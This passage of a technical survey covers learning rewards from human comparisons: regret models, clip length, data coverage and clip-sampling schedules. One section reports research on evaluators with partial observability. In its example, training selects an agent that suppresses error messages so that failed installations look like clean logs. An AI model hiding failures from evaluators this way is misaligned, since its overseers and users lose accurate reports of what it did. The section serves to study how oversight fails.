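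If evaluators judge by outcomes and make no errors, their choices also may not reveal whether a gamble is worth taking. Suppose an agent can play safe for 0 points or gamble, with equal chances of winning a prize and losing 10 points. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points but not if it is 9. In both cases, the evaluators rank winning first, playing safe second and losing last.

### What regret asks of the evaluator

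Knox and colleagues proved that the regret model is identifiable, whether or not evaluators make mistakes. A clip has zero regret, the minimum, only if every action in it was the best available. So the clips that evaluators rank highest are exactly those with the best actions, and together they show which actions are best in every state. Any other reward function that fits all the answers must rank the same clips highest, so it leads to the same behavior.

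In the example with one-step clips, the failing step has a regret of 2 when ordinary steps cost 4, and the first step of the alternative route has a regret of 0. When ordinary steps cost 6, the two figures swap, and so does the evaluator's choice. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the answers whenever it changes which actions are best. For tasks that involve chance, Knox and colleagues use a version of regret based on the expected result of each action:

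$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

Q\*(s, a) is the reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts perfectly afterward. When regret is calculated from Q\*, buying a winning lottery ticket and buying a losing one have the same regret, because both were the same decision.

To judge regret from a clip, a person has to know how well the agent could have done from the first frame and how well it can still do after the last. That is easy for a car about to hit a wall, but much harder for a chess position or a half-finished computer program. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that people judge regret will hold less well where they have less expertise. They also suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked. Evaluators in the Atari experiments were instructed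 to consider only the events in the clip, which steered them toward judging outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that every possible clip of a given length appears in the data. Code that discards all short episodes violates this assumption. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) still cites identifiability as an advantage of regret over partial return, but that advantage applies to unlimited data and isn't guaranteed for the few thousand clips that people watch.

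### One-step clips and the value of the future

Many training methods discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 2 points in ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the later reward is worth about 0.70, so the agent should take the 1 point now. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 1.81, so the agent should wait.

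A one-step clip contains only the reward at t = 0, which is multiplied by 1 whatever the discount factor γ is. Knox and colleagues show that, under the partial-return model, comparisons of one-step clips therefore contain no information about γ. They note that language model developers usually treat a whole response as a single step.

If the conversation ends with the response, judging that response alone loses no relevant information. It does when developers want a model to behave well over a long conversation. A clarifying question may be less useful now than an immediate answer but lead to a much better answer two turns later. Verdicts on single responses don't reveal how much immediate usefulness an evaluator would give up for that better answer, so developers have to choose the discount factor γ themselves. Under the regret model, the verdicts would depend on γ because evaluators would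 take into account the value of the state after the response. They would then have to predict how the conversation will go.

### Evaluators who see only part of each moment

So far the evaluator has seen everything that happens within a clip. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. In their model, an evaluator receives a sequence of observations, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. The belief B assigns a probability to each possible sequence of events. If G is the true return, meaning the total reward for a whole episode, the evaluator chooses between two sets of observations according to the return they expect in each case:

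$$P(\vec{o} \succ \vec{o}\,') = \text{logistic}\Big(\beta\big(\mathbb{E}_B[G \mid \vec{o}\,] - \mathbb{E}_B[G \mid \vec{o}\,']\big)\Big)$$

Here β sets how consistently the evaluator picks the option that looks better. Standard software treats these choices as judgments of the events themselves. Lang and colleagues proved that if each event always produces the same observation, then with unlimited comparisons this software selects the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that looks best on average. They write J for a policy's true average return and J_obs for its apparent average return.

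They then define two ways in which a policy can go wrong, both relative to the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** evaluators overestimate the policy's returns by more on average, and its apparent return is higher.
- **Overjustification:** evaluators underestimate the policy's returns by less on average, but its true return is lower. The agent pays too much to make its good work visible.

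Neither definition requires the agent to intend anything. The main theorem covers cases in which training selects a policy that is not truly the best and could not have selected the best one. In these cases, the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Lang and colleagues analyze an example in which an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent earns 1 point for installing a graphics driver. It can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards, which earns 10 points if it works and loses 5 if it visibly fails. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure then loses 6 points, because the user dislikes hidden failures, but the log looks exactly as it would if the agent had stopped after the driver.

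Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and an evaluator who sees only the driver in the log thinks there is a 50 percent chance of a hidden failure. To this evaluator, the log is worth

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1 - 6) = -2$$

A log with a visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so silence looks better than an error message. The table's first two columns of figures show this result. The last two are for a harder installation that succeeds 10 percent of the time, with an evaluator who is 90 percent sure that silence means a hidden failure.

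| Policy | True return, easier case | Apparent return, easier case | True return, harder case | Apparent return, harder case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the easier case, training selects the policy that hides errors, which looks 1.5 points better than it is. This result is called deceptive inflation. If the evaluator's suspicion exceeds five in six, training selects the honest policy instead. In the harder case, the agent should stop after the driver, but a suspicious evaluator suspects that the short log hides errors. Training therefore selects the honest attempt that will probably fail, which is called overjustification.

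In the harder case, trying with errors hidden always looks better than stopping, however suspicious evaluators are, as long as success is possible. Stopping always leaves the ambiguous log, while trying with errors hidden leaves either the same log or a visible success.

Evaluators err partly because they lack information and partly because their beliefs stay the same while training changes the agent. Lang and colleagues note that if evaluators knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, their expectations would be right on average even if they saw nothing. Evaluators could correct some of the error if they learned how often silence in the log had hidden a failure, but to learn this they would occasionally need to check what the log left out.

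The examples are deliberately small, with one evaluator whose values never change. The observations depend only on the state of the computer, so the theory doesn't cover an agent that writes a report on its own work. *RLHS* (2025) points out that the theory also leaves out what happens to users after the interaction ends, for instance when they act on bad advice.

### Correcting for what evaluators believe

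If developers knew exactly what evaluators believe on seeing each log, their software could allow for it. Lang and colleagues calculated what would remain unknown. A return function G̃ fits all the answers exactly when

$$\tilde{G} = G + G' + c, \qquad G' \in \ker \mathbf{B} \cap \text{im}\,\boldsymbol{\Gamma}$$

The constant c is harmless here because it is added only once per episode. **Γ** sums the rewards for individual states into a return, and **B** averages returns according to the evaluator's beliefs. G′ is thus any change to the rewards that averages to zero for every possible log. Lang and colleagues call the set of such changes the ambiguity.

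In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks both equally likely, adding 100 points to the reward for success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without suppression changes none of the evaluator's answers, but an agent trained on the altered rewards would always suppress errors. Better software can't recover the missing information, because the answers don't contain it. The ambiguity disappears in another example, where the agent can accept a penalty to get a more detailed log.

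Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated evaluator in four settings of these two examples. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four. Software with the correct beliefs built in chose the right policy in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

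Writing down a person's belief about every possible sequence of events is hopeless outside toy problems. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as "CUDA works" or "an error was hidden". Each episode has true feature strengths λ, each observation gives the evaluator believed strengths ε, and a list R records how much the evaluator likes each feature:

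$$\text{true value} = \langle \lambda, R \rangle, \qquad \text{evaluator's verdict} = \langle \epsilon, R \rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the sum of each strength times its value. For example, if a robot hand only appeared to grasp a ball, software given the evaluator's belief could attribute the approval to grasping instead of to the hand's actual position.

If an evaluator never suspects a hidden error in any log, the believed strength of that feature is always zero, so its value never affects a verdict. If one log makes them suspect a hidden error with a strength of 0.3 and nothing else in the log affects the verdict, a verdict of −1.8 implies a value of −1.8/0.3 = −6. Lang and Forré proved that the true returns can be recovered if some way of adding and subtracting the believed feature strengths reproduces the true strengths in every possible episode. Developers can therefore recover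 the returns even when evaluators are wrong about what they saw, as long as the evaluators' beliefs vary enough and the developers know what those beliefs are.

The second condition is the difficult one. Lang and Forré relax it by showing that a richer model can replace the evaluator's exact beliefs if its features translate linearly into the evaluator's. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI model, but the paper is theoretical and does not test this. It also assumes that evaluators give numerical verdicts, and covers choices between two options only in an appendix.

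### How much the comparisons must cover

Real datasets are finite, so theorists also ask which behavior the comparisons must include to guarantee a good result. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the condition for ordinary learning from stored data, where each step is recorded with its reward. The data must include every state and action that the best policy would visit, with reasonable frequency. Otherwise, no algorithm can guarantee to do better than the policy that produced the data.

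Comparisons require more. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider a fixed set of N comparisons between whole episodes. For a candidate reward function r, let e_r be its error about how much better one episode is than another. Their coverage coefficient is

$$C = \max\left\{0,\; \sup_r \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{target, reference}}[\,e_r\,]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[\,e_r^2\,]}}\right\}$$

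The numerator measures the error in comparing the target policy, the one the developers hope to match, with some reference behavior. The denominator measures the error on the pairs that evaluators actually compared. The supremum, sup, takes the worst case over the candidate reward functions. If some candidate is right about all the compared pairs but scores the target policy too low, C is infinite and the theorem gives no guarantee. Otherwise, the trained policy falls short of the target by at most an amount proportional to C/√N. If C doubles, evaluators have to make four times as many comparisons to keep the same bound.

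Evaluators' choices can fail to reveal the best behavior even when every individual step appears in the data. Suppose an agent chooses A or B at each of two steps, and the stored episodes are all AB or BA. Each choice appears at each step in half of the episodes. AB and BA tie whether A earns 1 point and B earns nothing, or the reverse. The best behavior is AA in the first case and BB in the second, but the evaluators saw neither, so their choices can't distinguish the two cases. Zhan and colleagues proved the general result that, with step-by-step coverage alone, the learned behavior can remain much worse than the best behavior however many comparisons there are.

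In the worst case, the data has to cover whole episodes, which is far more demanding than covering individual steps. If the stored data contains the right action half the time at each of 25 independent steps, a target policy that always takes the right action is twice as likely as the data to take it at any one step, but 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as likely to produce the complete sequence. The coverage coefficient can be much smaller if the reward depends on a few known features, such as a robot's height and speed.

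*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) distinguishes two requirements for the data. The data must cover the transitions, so that the software can learn how the environment works, and the pairs must differ in every feature that affects the reward. A thousand pairs in which both robots fall in the same way would give the software plenty of data on how falling happens, but none on how bad a fall is compared with staying upright.

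These conditions don't require the data to contain every failure. Zhan and colleagues' method keeps all the reward functions that fit the answers reasonably well, then chooses the policy that does best under the least favorable of them. A policy that leads to situations the data doesn't cover gets a low score because some plausible reward function rates it badly. Comparisons that cover good behavior can therefore be enough. Ordinary RLHF trains on a single best-guess reward function or an average of several, which may rate an unseen failure too highly. The cautious method is hard to compute in general, and its guarantee doesn't extend to simpler methods that skip the worst-case step.

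Zhan and colleagues also analyze evaluators who compare two actions in the same situation by their long-term consequences, a judgment close to regret. The data then only has to cover individual situations and actions, under an added condition that limits near-ties between actions. This narrower coverage is enough because the evaluators have to predict what each action will lead to.

For language models, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, compare two ways of using a fixed set of human comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the language model directly to fit the comparisons. The other method is RLHF with a reward model, which scores new responses during training. Song and colleagues proved that DPO needs global coverage, in which every possible response to every prompt has at least some minimum chance of appearing in the data:

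$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C \quad \text{for every policy } \pi$$

Here π(y | x) is the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the original model, which supplied the responses for comparison.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the original model only ever produces the first two, so evaluators compare only those. DPO's training objective depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the two compared responses. A model that gives the third response 90 percent of the time therefore fits the comparisons perfectly if it divides the remaining 10 percent between the first two in the right ratio.

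RLHF avoids this failure because it penalizes drifting from the original model, and the penalty becomes infinite for a response that the original model would never give. Song and colleagues proved that RLHF therefore needs data to cover only the policies near the original model. The guarantee can still be weak, since a response that the original model rarely gave may become much more common before the penalty outweighs the reward.

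Evaluators don't see the new responses in this kind of RLHF. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyzes the alternative, in which the model being trained keeps generating responses for new comparisons.

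## Experiments on clip length and episode endings

Experiments have found that clips can be too short for evaluators to understand, or too short to show both an event and its consequence. They have also found that a set of clips can include many failures without showing whether an episode should continue or end. Longer clips usually seem to work better when experimenters hold the number of comparisons constant, and shorter clips often seem better when they hold the amount of footage constant.

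### Clip length and viewing time

In their work on games and simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues noticed that the reward model learned significantly more from each comparison when the clips were longer, but significantly less from each frame. They give no figures for this. People needed a while to understand the situation in even a short clip, and for longer clips the judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length.

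Christiano and colleagues looked for the shortest clip at which judging time was already growing linearly with clip length. They settled on 1.5 seconds for the robots, which is 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 1.7 seconds for the Atari games. Their contractors answered the average comparison in 3 to 5 seconds. Very short clips are inefficient because the evaluator has to get oriented before judging them. If an evaluator needs two seconds for this and then watches both clips at normal speed, a pair of 0.1-second clips takes 2.2 seconds and a pair of 1.5-second clips takes 5 seconds, so the longer pair shows 15 times as much footage in little more than twice the time.

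Single frames did much worse than clips on the robot tasks. The researchers didn't test single frames on Atari, because their reward model for Atari needs several consecutive frames. They estimated that matching the clips' results with single frames would have taken significantly more comparisons. These tests used synthetic labels, so human confusion can't explain the difference. In the Atari games, people often found longer clips easier to compare, because a single frame gives too little context.

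Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole episodes. Christiano and colleagues used short clips, and they estimate that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than ten times as much human time. The tasks and learning methods also differed, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much time short clips save per comparison.

The clearest sign that clips can be too short for people comes from Qbert, a game in which the player changes the color of blocks while avoiding enemies and the edge. After 5,500 human comparisons the agent still could not beat the first level, but with synthetic labels it eventually played about as well as an agent trained on the game's real score. Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert may be confusing and hard to evaluate. The synthetic labels came from clips of the same length and were good enough to learn from,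 which fits this explanation. But the researchers trained only one agent per game on human labels and report no test of longer Qbert clips. They also mention human error, inconsistent contractors and an uneven pace of labeling as reasons why human labels sometimes did worse.

### Instructions to ignore the past and the future

The contractors first played each Atari game for five minutes, then picked the clip in which "better things happen". Their instructions were to judge only what they witnessed and not to worry about how the agent had got into its situation, for example how many lives it had left.

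In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, and the instructions list running out of air as very bad. An agent that stays underwater too long makes its mistake well before it loses the submarine. Contractors are supposed to disregard trouble they can see coming, so they should rate a clip of the agent shooting fish while the air runs low as good play, a clip of the loss as very bad, and a clip that starts after the loss as average. Each clip lasts 1.7 seconds, so the mistake and its consequence almost never appear in the same one.

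The agent can still learn to surface in time. Its training maximizes predicted reward over many steps, so if the reward model penalizes the loss, the learning algorithm can attribute the penalty to earlier choices. This works only if some clips show the loss and the loss comes soon enough after those choices. The Atari agents used a discount factor of 0.99 per step, at 15 steps per second, so a penalty five seconds away counts for 47 percent of its full size, and one 30 seconds away for about 1 percent.

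Some of the robot instructions also depend on the clip being long enough. In one task, a robot arm has to reach a target, and contractors were told to prefer an arm that stays at a medium distance over one that is near for a while and then far. If the arm alternates every few seconds, a 1.5-second clip usually shows it in only one of the two positions, so contractors can't penalize the alternation.

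The wording of the question can change what people judge. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, participants compared short routes of a delivery vehicle. Answers matched partial return 54.8 percent of the time when the question was "Which path do you prefer?" and 65.2 percent when it asked which path had better immediate outcomes. Asking which path reflected better decision-making made little difference to the match with regret, which was 68.7 percent, compared with 69.9 percent under the neutral question. Each version had only nine participants, but the results suggest that people tend to consider the future unless someone steers them away from it, as the Atari instructions did.

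### The delivery grid

The vehicle and its map come from Knox and colleagues, who used them to test their theory on people. A van moves one cell at a time on a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either ends the episode. Each move loses 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A roadblock takes away another point and a coin adds one, so a coin can at best cancel the points lost on a move. The best plan from every cell is to drive to the destination.

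Participants learned these rules as dollar amounts, practiced driving the van, and then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips each. Knox and colleagues started with 143 people. They removed 58 who did poorly on a test of understanding and another 35 who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. The remaining 50 people supplied 1,812 judgments. Because anyone who preferred hitting a sheep was removed, this dataset can't show how often people misjudge a visible failure.

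The judgments fit regret better than partial return. Knox and colleagues also fitted a more flexible formula with separate weights for the reward inside a clip, the best possible future at its end, and the best possible future at its start. The future at the end received 94 percent as much weight as the reward inside the clip, and the future at the start received 53 percent. Both figures would be zero under partial return and 100 percent under regret. People who knew the rules and had practiced on the map thus gave considerable weight to what would happen after a three-step clip.

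### Removing the clips that end early

Knox and colleagues collected the 1,812 judgments in two stages, 1,437 of them in the first. Some first-stage clips ended at the destination or at a sheep, but always on the third and last step, and the researchers paired each of these clips only with another that ended in the same state.

From these judgments alone, software that assumed regret learned to drive almost perfectly, while software that assumed partial return learned to drive worse than a van moving at random. The researchers then ran a second stage solely to help the partial-return model. It added two kinds of pairs:

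- One clip reaches an ending and the other does not.
- One clip ends on its third step, and the other is the same clip started one or two steps later, so that it ends early and its remaining steps are blank.

The table shows how well the van drove after training on different parts of the data. A score of 1 is the best possible, 0 is no better than random moves, and Knox and colleagues count anything above 0.9 as near-optimal.

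| Judgments used | Ending compared with no ending | Early-terminating clips | Score with partial return | Score with regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | No | No | −12.7 | 0.999 |
| Everything except pairs with early-terminating clips | Yes | No | −12.7 | 0.999 |
| Everything | Yes | Yes | Above 0.9 | Above 0.9 |

The early-terminating clips caused the difference in scores. Without them, both clips in every pair contain three real steps, so the partial-return software can't learn whether an extra step adds or subtracts reward. If it gets the sign wrong, the van may get the most learned reward by never arriving. It then accumulates road penalties indefinitely, so its score can fall far below that of random driving.

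This problem can occur even when evaluators see failures. All three datasets include collisions with sheep. In the second, people compared clips in which the episode ended with clips in which it did not, and the researchers excluded everyone who ever preferred a collision. The partial-return software still failed because it lacked comparisons between taking more steps and taking fewer. An early arrival at the destination can supply that information just as well as an early crash.

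Knox and colleagues never removed the clips with sheep collisions, so their experiment doesn't show that evaluators don't need to see failures. To test that, they would have had to remove all of those clips, keep the early arrivals, and count how often the trained van hit sheep. The −12.7 result also comes from a single map.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* describes a later experiment on the same map that supports the same conclusion. Some participants were trained to judge by partial return and others were not. Every group judged the same 500 pairs of clips, including 72 in which one clip ended early while the other ran for three steps. The researchers built most of the remaining clips from random moves to imitate ordinary data collection. Among participants trained to judge by partial return, 75.5 percent of answers matched it, but software that assumed partial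 return often failed to learn near-optimal driving even from their answers.

The researchers suspected that the data still lacked some of the necessary pairs, so they added 50 in which one clip reached the destination early and the other did not end. With these, the partial-return software reached near-optimal driving more often for every group and every amount of data, while results with regret stayed about the same. This supports their explanation, but the labels for the extra pairs were synthetic and followed partial return exactly, so they were cleaner than human answers. The researchers also report no run with 50 extra ordinary pairs, so it is unclear how much of the gain came simply from having more data.

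The 72 pairs also show that a dataset can contain early endings and still be inadequate. Counting endings helps check coverage, but it also matters which endings they are and what the evaluators compare them with.

### A hundred generated tasks

Knox and colleagues also generated 100 variants of the delivery task with different sizes, obstacles and rewards. The grids ranged from 5 by 3 to 10 by 15 cells, and up to 30 percent of the cells ended the episode in failure. Each clip had a random start and three random moves, so some ended early by chance. Each model learned from synthetic labels generated with its own formula.

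| Comparisons | Tasks with near-optimal results, regret | Tasks with near-optimal results, partial return |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

When the researchers excluded clips that ended early, results with partial return got worse, while results with regret did not noticeably change. The human data had shown the same pattern on one map, and this test extends it to many maps. It also rules out human inconsistency as the cause, since no humans took part.

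The figures in the table show how informative each kind of judgment would be if people gave it consistently, not which kind people actually give. When Knox and colleagues tested software on the kind of judgment it wasn't designed for, software designed for partial return did better than software designed for regret. A mismatch is therefore more harmful when developers assume regret but their instructions lead evaluators to judge only immediate outcomes.

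The researchers varied the clip length from 1 to 20 steps on 30 of the tasks while keeping the number of comparisons the same. They measured the relationship between length and success with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if longer clips always do better and 0 if length makes no difference.

| Model and labels | Average τ | Effect of longer clips |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return, error-free labels | 0.80 | Large |
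| Partial return, labels with errors | 0.51 | Smaller but visible |
| Regret, error-free labels | 0.25 | Not statistically significant |
| Regret, labels with errors | 0.47 | Minor |

At 20 steps, the two models performed about equally well with error-free labels. This fits the theory that a short clip may not show whether a long route is worth taking. Opposite corners of the largest grid are only 23 moves apart, so a 20-step clip is long enough to contain almost any direct route. A longer clip covers more events, but Knox and colleagues suspect that this makes it harder to work out which of them the evaluator liked.

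Lengthening the clips also increased the amount of data and the chance of an early ending. A dataset of 20-step clips contains up to 20 times as many steps as one with the same number of one-step clips, so the experiment can't show which length makes the best use of an evaluator's time. A one-step clip can't end early, but a van making 20 random moves has many chances to, so some of the benefit that the partial-return model got from longer clips may have come from early endings.

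Synthetic labels are a good way to test whether a set of clips contains enough information, because they follow the same rule in every dataset. If learning fails even with perfectly consistent labels, more careful evaluators won't fix it. Success with synthetic labels is weaker evidence that learning would work with human evaluators, who may need time to follow a clip, overlook a failure or answer "can't tell", as the Qbert example suggests.

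In small grids, a program can calculate the best behavior exactly, so researchers know when an agent has learned the wrong goal. The reward is also a weighted sum of a few known features, so whatever the software learns about one sheep applies to all of them. A reward model that works from video has to recognize a fall in positions it has never seen, so gaps in coverage could hurt it more. The advantage of regret could also shrink in larger tasks, because the software has to estimate the best possible future for each reward function it considers. On the delivery map, it did so using 70 driving strategies calculated in advance.

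### Clip length with a fixed amount of footage

*SP3O*, published in August 2026, analyzes which clip length works best when evaluators can watch only a limited number of steps. Its method trains the agent directly from comparisons, without a reward model. The paper assumes that evaluators add up the rewards in a clip and guess how well the agent they are watching will do afterward. This requires less knowledge than judging clips by regret, because evaluators don't have to know the best possible behavior.

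If evaluators watch N steps in each round of training and their guesses about the future are off by at most ν, the error in estimating the agent's performance from L-step clips is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{L}{N}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta}} \;+\; \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

The first term grows with clip length because the same footage yields fewer clips. The second term shrinks because evaluators see more of what happens and guess only about a later, more heavily discounted future. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, lengthening clips from 5 to 20 steps doubles the first term and reduces the second by 14 percent. Four times as much footage halves the first term at any clip length but doesn't change the second, so longer clips become worthwhile as the footage increases.

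The researchers tested this on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with clips of 5 to 40 steps and six different amounts of footage. They repeated the training 4,000 times with different random seeds. As predicted, the best clip length rose with the amount of footage.

People could not have supplied the judgments for this experiment. In the standard setup, each training run used nine million steps of footage, and the simulated evaluators judged every pair 50 times. Even the smallest amount of footage tested, about 560,000 steps, is twice what people watched in each of the Atari runs by Christiano and colleagues. In the formula, viewing time is proportional to the amount of footage, but people also need time to get oriented at the start of each clip, which favors longer clips than the formula suggests.

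The simulated evaluators also had the unusual advantage of knowing how the run continued, because the researchers used the rewards the agent later collected as the guess about the future. The experiment therefore shows how useful clips are to an evaluator with this knowledge. It provides little evidence about falls, because the researchers left out robot tasks in which episodes very often end before the time limit.

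The paper also compares clips with whole episodes, giving its main rivals the same amount of footage. On the longest runs of three robot tasks, SP3O with at least one of its clip lengths outperformed three methods that compare whole episodes. In a test aimed at making a language model's text less toxic, the researchers compared single sentences instead of whole passages. As the passages grew from 64 to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), toxicity fell faster with sentence comparisons and more slowly with whole-passage comparisons. A program that scores toxicity labeled the comparisons. A toxic sentence is usually recognizable on its own, so the test provides little evidence about faults that emerge only over several paragraphs.

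### Endings that depend on luck

Even when evaluators see how an episode ends, the software can learn the wrong behavior if chance decided the ending. Knox and colleagues tested this on 5-by-5 grids with synthetic labels. A safe ending earned 50 points. A risky one earned 1,000 points half the time and lost 50 the other half, for an average of 475, so the agent should usually have taken the risk. With 3,000 comparisons, software that assumed the labels reflected regret learned near-optimal behavior on all ten grids, while software that assumed they reflected partial return did so on none.

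Clips can also show lucky endings more often than they occur. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent can play safe or take a gamble that succeeds only 10 percent of the time. In the example's small set of comparisons, the gamble succeeds in three of the five clips that show it. Software that assumes partial return gives the decision to gamble part of the credit for those successes, and so rates gambling above playing safe.

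Their method instead learns how good an action was given what happened next. It then averages over the outcomes found in a much larger collection of unlabeled recordings:

$$r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future} \mid s,a}\big[\,r(s,a \mid \text{future})\,\big]$$

Suppose the software learns a value of +1 for a gamble that wins and −1 for one that loses. Gambling is then worth an average of 0.2 over the five labeled clips, but −0.8 over recordings in which it wins 10 percent of the time. Developers could also average over unlabeled recordings to correct for a sampling rule that shows failures too rarely, as long as the labeled clips include some failures and the unlabeled recordings contain them in realistic proportions.

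The correction covers only consequences that evaluators could see. Gao and colleagues consider a fixed number of steps after each action, but stop at the end of the clip. If an agent damages a machine on the last step of a clip and the machine breaks down a minute later, the breakdown doesn't affect the value that the method learns from that comparison.

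## Experiments on which clips are chosen and which judgments are kept

Even when clips are long enough and include episode endings, a program must still choose which ones people see and when. Developers then decide which judgments to keep. Experiments have tested several rules for each step. Most measured how well the trained agent performed, and only a few checked which behavior the evaluators saw.

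### How disagreement sampling works

Christiano and colleagues wanted to spend people's time on comparisons whose answers the reward model could not already predict. Their program chose clips in five steps:

1. It trains three reward models on the judgments collected so far. Each model learns from its own random sample of the judgments, which leaves out about 37 percent of them.
2. It draws ten times as many pairs of clips as people will see.
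3. For each pair, every reward model predicts the probability that a person will prefer the first clip.
4. The program calculates the variance of the three predictions, a measure of how far apart they are.
5. It shows people the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance.

Suppose the three models make these predictions for a walking robot:

| First clip compared with second clip | Predicted preference for the first clip | Variance |
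|---|---|---|
| Hopping and shuffling | 20%, 50%, 80% | 0.06 |
| Walking and standing still | 95%, 97%, 99% | 0.0003 |
| Diving forward onto the ground and walking | 90%, 92%, 94% | 0.0003 |

The program will show people the first pair. It will probably skip the second, which does no harm because the models are right about it. But it will also skip the third, where all three models are wrong. They may have learned from earlier clips that moving forward fast is good, and a dive is fast. The variance measures only whether the models agree, so it can't distinguish a shared mistake from a correct judgment.

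The method can work because separately trained models often disagree about unfamiliar behavior. It can also find more examples of a failure once someone has judged one. If a single judgment in a large database concerns a dive, there is about a 70 percent chance that at least one of the three models trains on it and at least one does not. The models may then disagree about other dives, and the program will start to select them. If nobody has judged a dive yet, the models' training data cannot differ in this way.

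### Disagreement compared with random choice

Christiano and colleagues called their method of choosing pairs of clips a crude approximation, and wrote that a program would ideally choose each comparison by the expected value of the information in the answer. They compared their method with choosing pairs at random, using 700 synthetic labels per run on the robot tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games. In some tasks, the agent performed worse with their method.

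Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games in a follow-up project, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They found that disagreement sampling was no better than random choice and slowed the reward model's updates, so they dropped it and used a single reward model.

Lee and colleagues got a better result on Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot. Agents trained with PEBBLE did best when the program chose pairs by how much several reward models disagreed, or by how unsure a single reward model was of the answer. PEBBLE's initial practice phase may have given the program more useful pairs to choose from.

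Lee and colleagues also tried choosing pairs so that no candidate was far from the nearest chosen pair, measuring distance by the robots' positions and movements. This method was no better than random choice and took longer. The distance measure does not account for whether a difference matters, so an unusual but harmless posture can count for as much as a fall.

### Most judgments come early

For the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of the comparisons from an agent that had not begun to learn. In a run with 700 comparisons, that is 175. They then reduced the rate of labeling in proportion to

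$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T + 2{,}000{,}000}$$

where T is the number of steps the agent has trained for. The rate halves after 2 million steps and falls to a fifth after 8 million. They wanted a good reward model from the start, but also enough later judgments to keep up as the agent reached new situations.

An untrained robot falls over constantly, so this schedule can show people plenty of early failures. But some failures, such as tripping at high speed after running well for a minute, happen only later in training, when people are judging far fewer clips.

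The schedule of Ibarz and colleagues makes it possible to estimate the difference. They collected 500 judgments before the main training and 6,300 during its 50 million steps, at a rate that halved after the first 5 million. If the rate followed their formula exactly, the judgments were distributed roughly like this:

| Part of training | Judgments | Share of steps shown |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 million steps | 1,820 | 1.8% |
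| Last 10 million steps | 530 | 0.26% |

Evaluators were about seven times as likely to see a given step from the first 5 million as one from the last 10 million.

Human evaluators also add delays. In the experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, people labeled clips about every six hours, and the agent trained for about 1.2 million steps between sessions. An agent could pick up a bad habit just after one session and practice it until the next. Christiano and colleagues suspected that their contractors' uneven pace had concentrated the judgments on a narrow range of situations. In one robot task, progress was irregular because a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

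Another schedule may not do better. Lee and colleagues tested schedules that asked for fewer comparisons over time, more over time, or the same number in every session. With error-free synthetic labels and the same total number of comparisons, neither changing schedule did much better than the constant one in most tasks. They measured the agent's average reward, which a rare late failure might barely affect.

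### What happens when the judgments stop

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the judgments at the beginning of training. On Atari, this version had 5,000 synthetic labels, nearly as many as the usual 5,500. In Pong, a table tennis game, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence over and over.

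The researchers think this happened because the agent's behavior changes during training, so a reward model based on early clips captures only part of the goal. An agent new to Pong often misses the ball and rarely scores, so its clips would give the reward model many examples of lost points and few of points won. Scoring is probably the part of the goal that the model misses, but the experiment did not test this by varying the number of scoring clips separately.

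Ibarz and colleagues stopped the judgments later. For each of their nine games, they took the reward model from their most successful run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while judgments were still coming in, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

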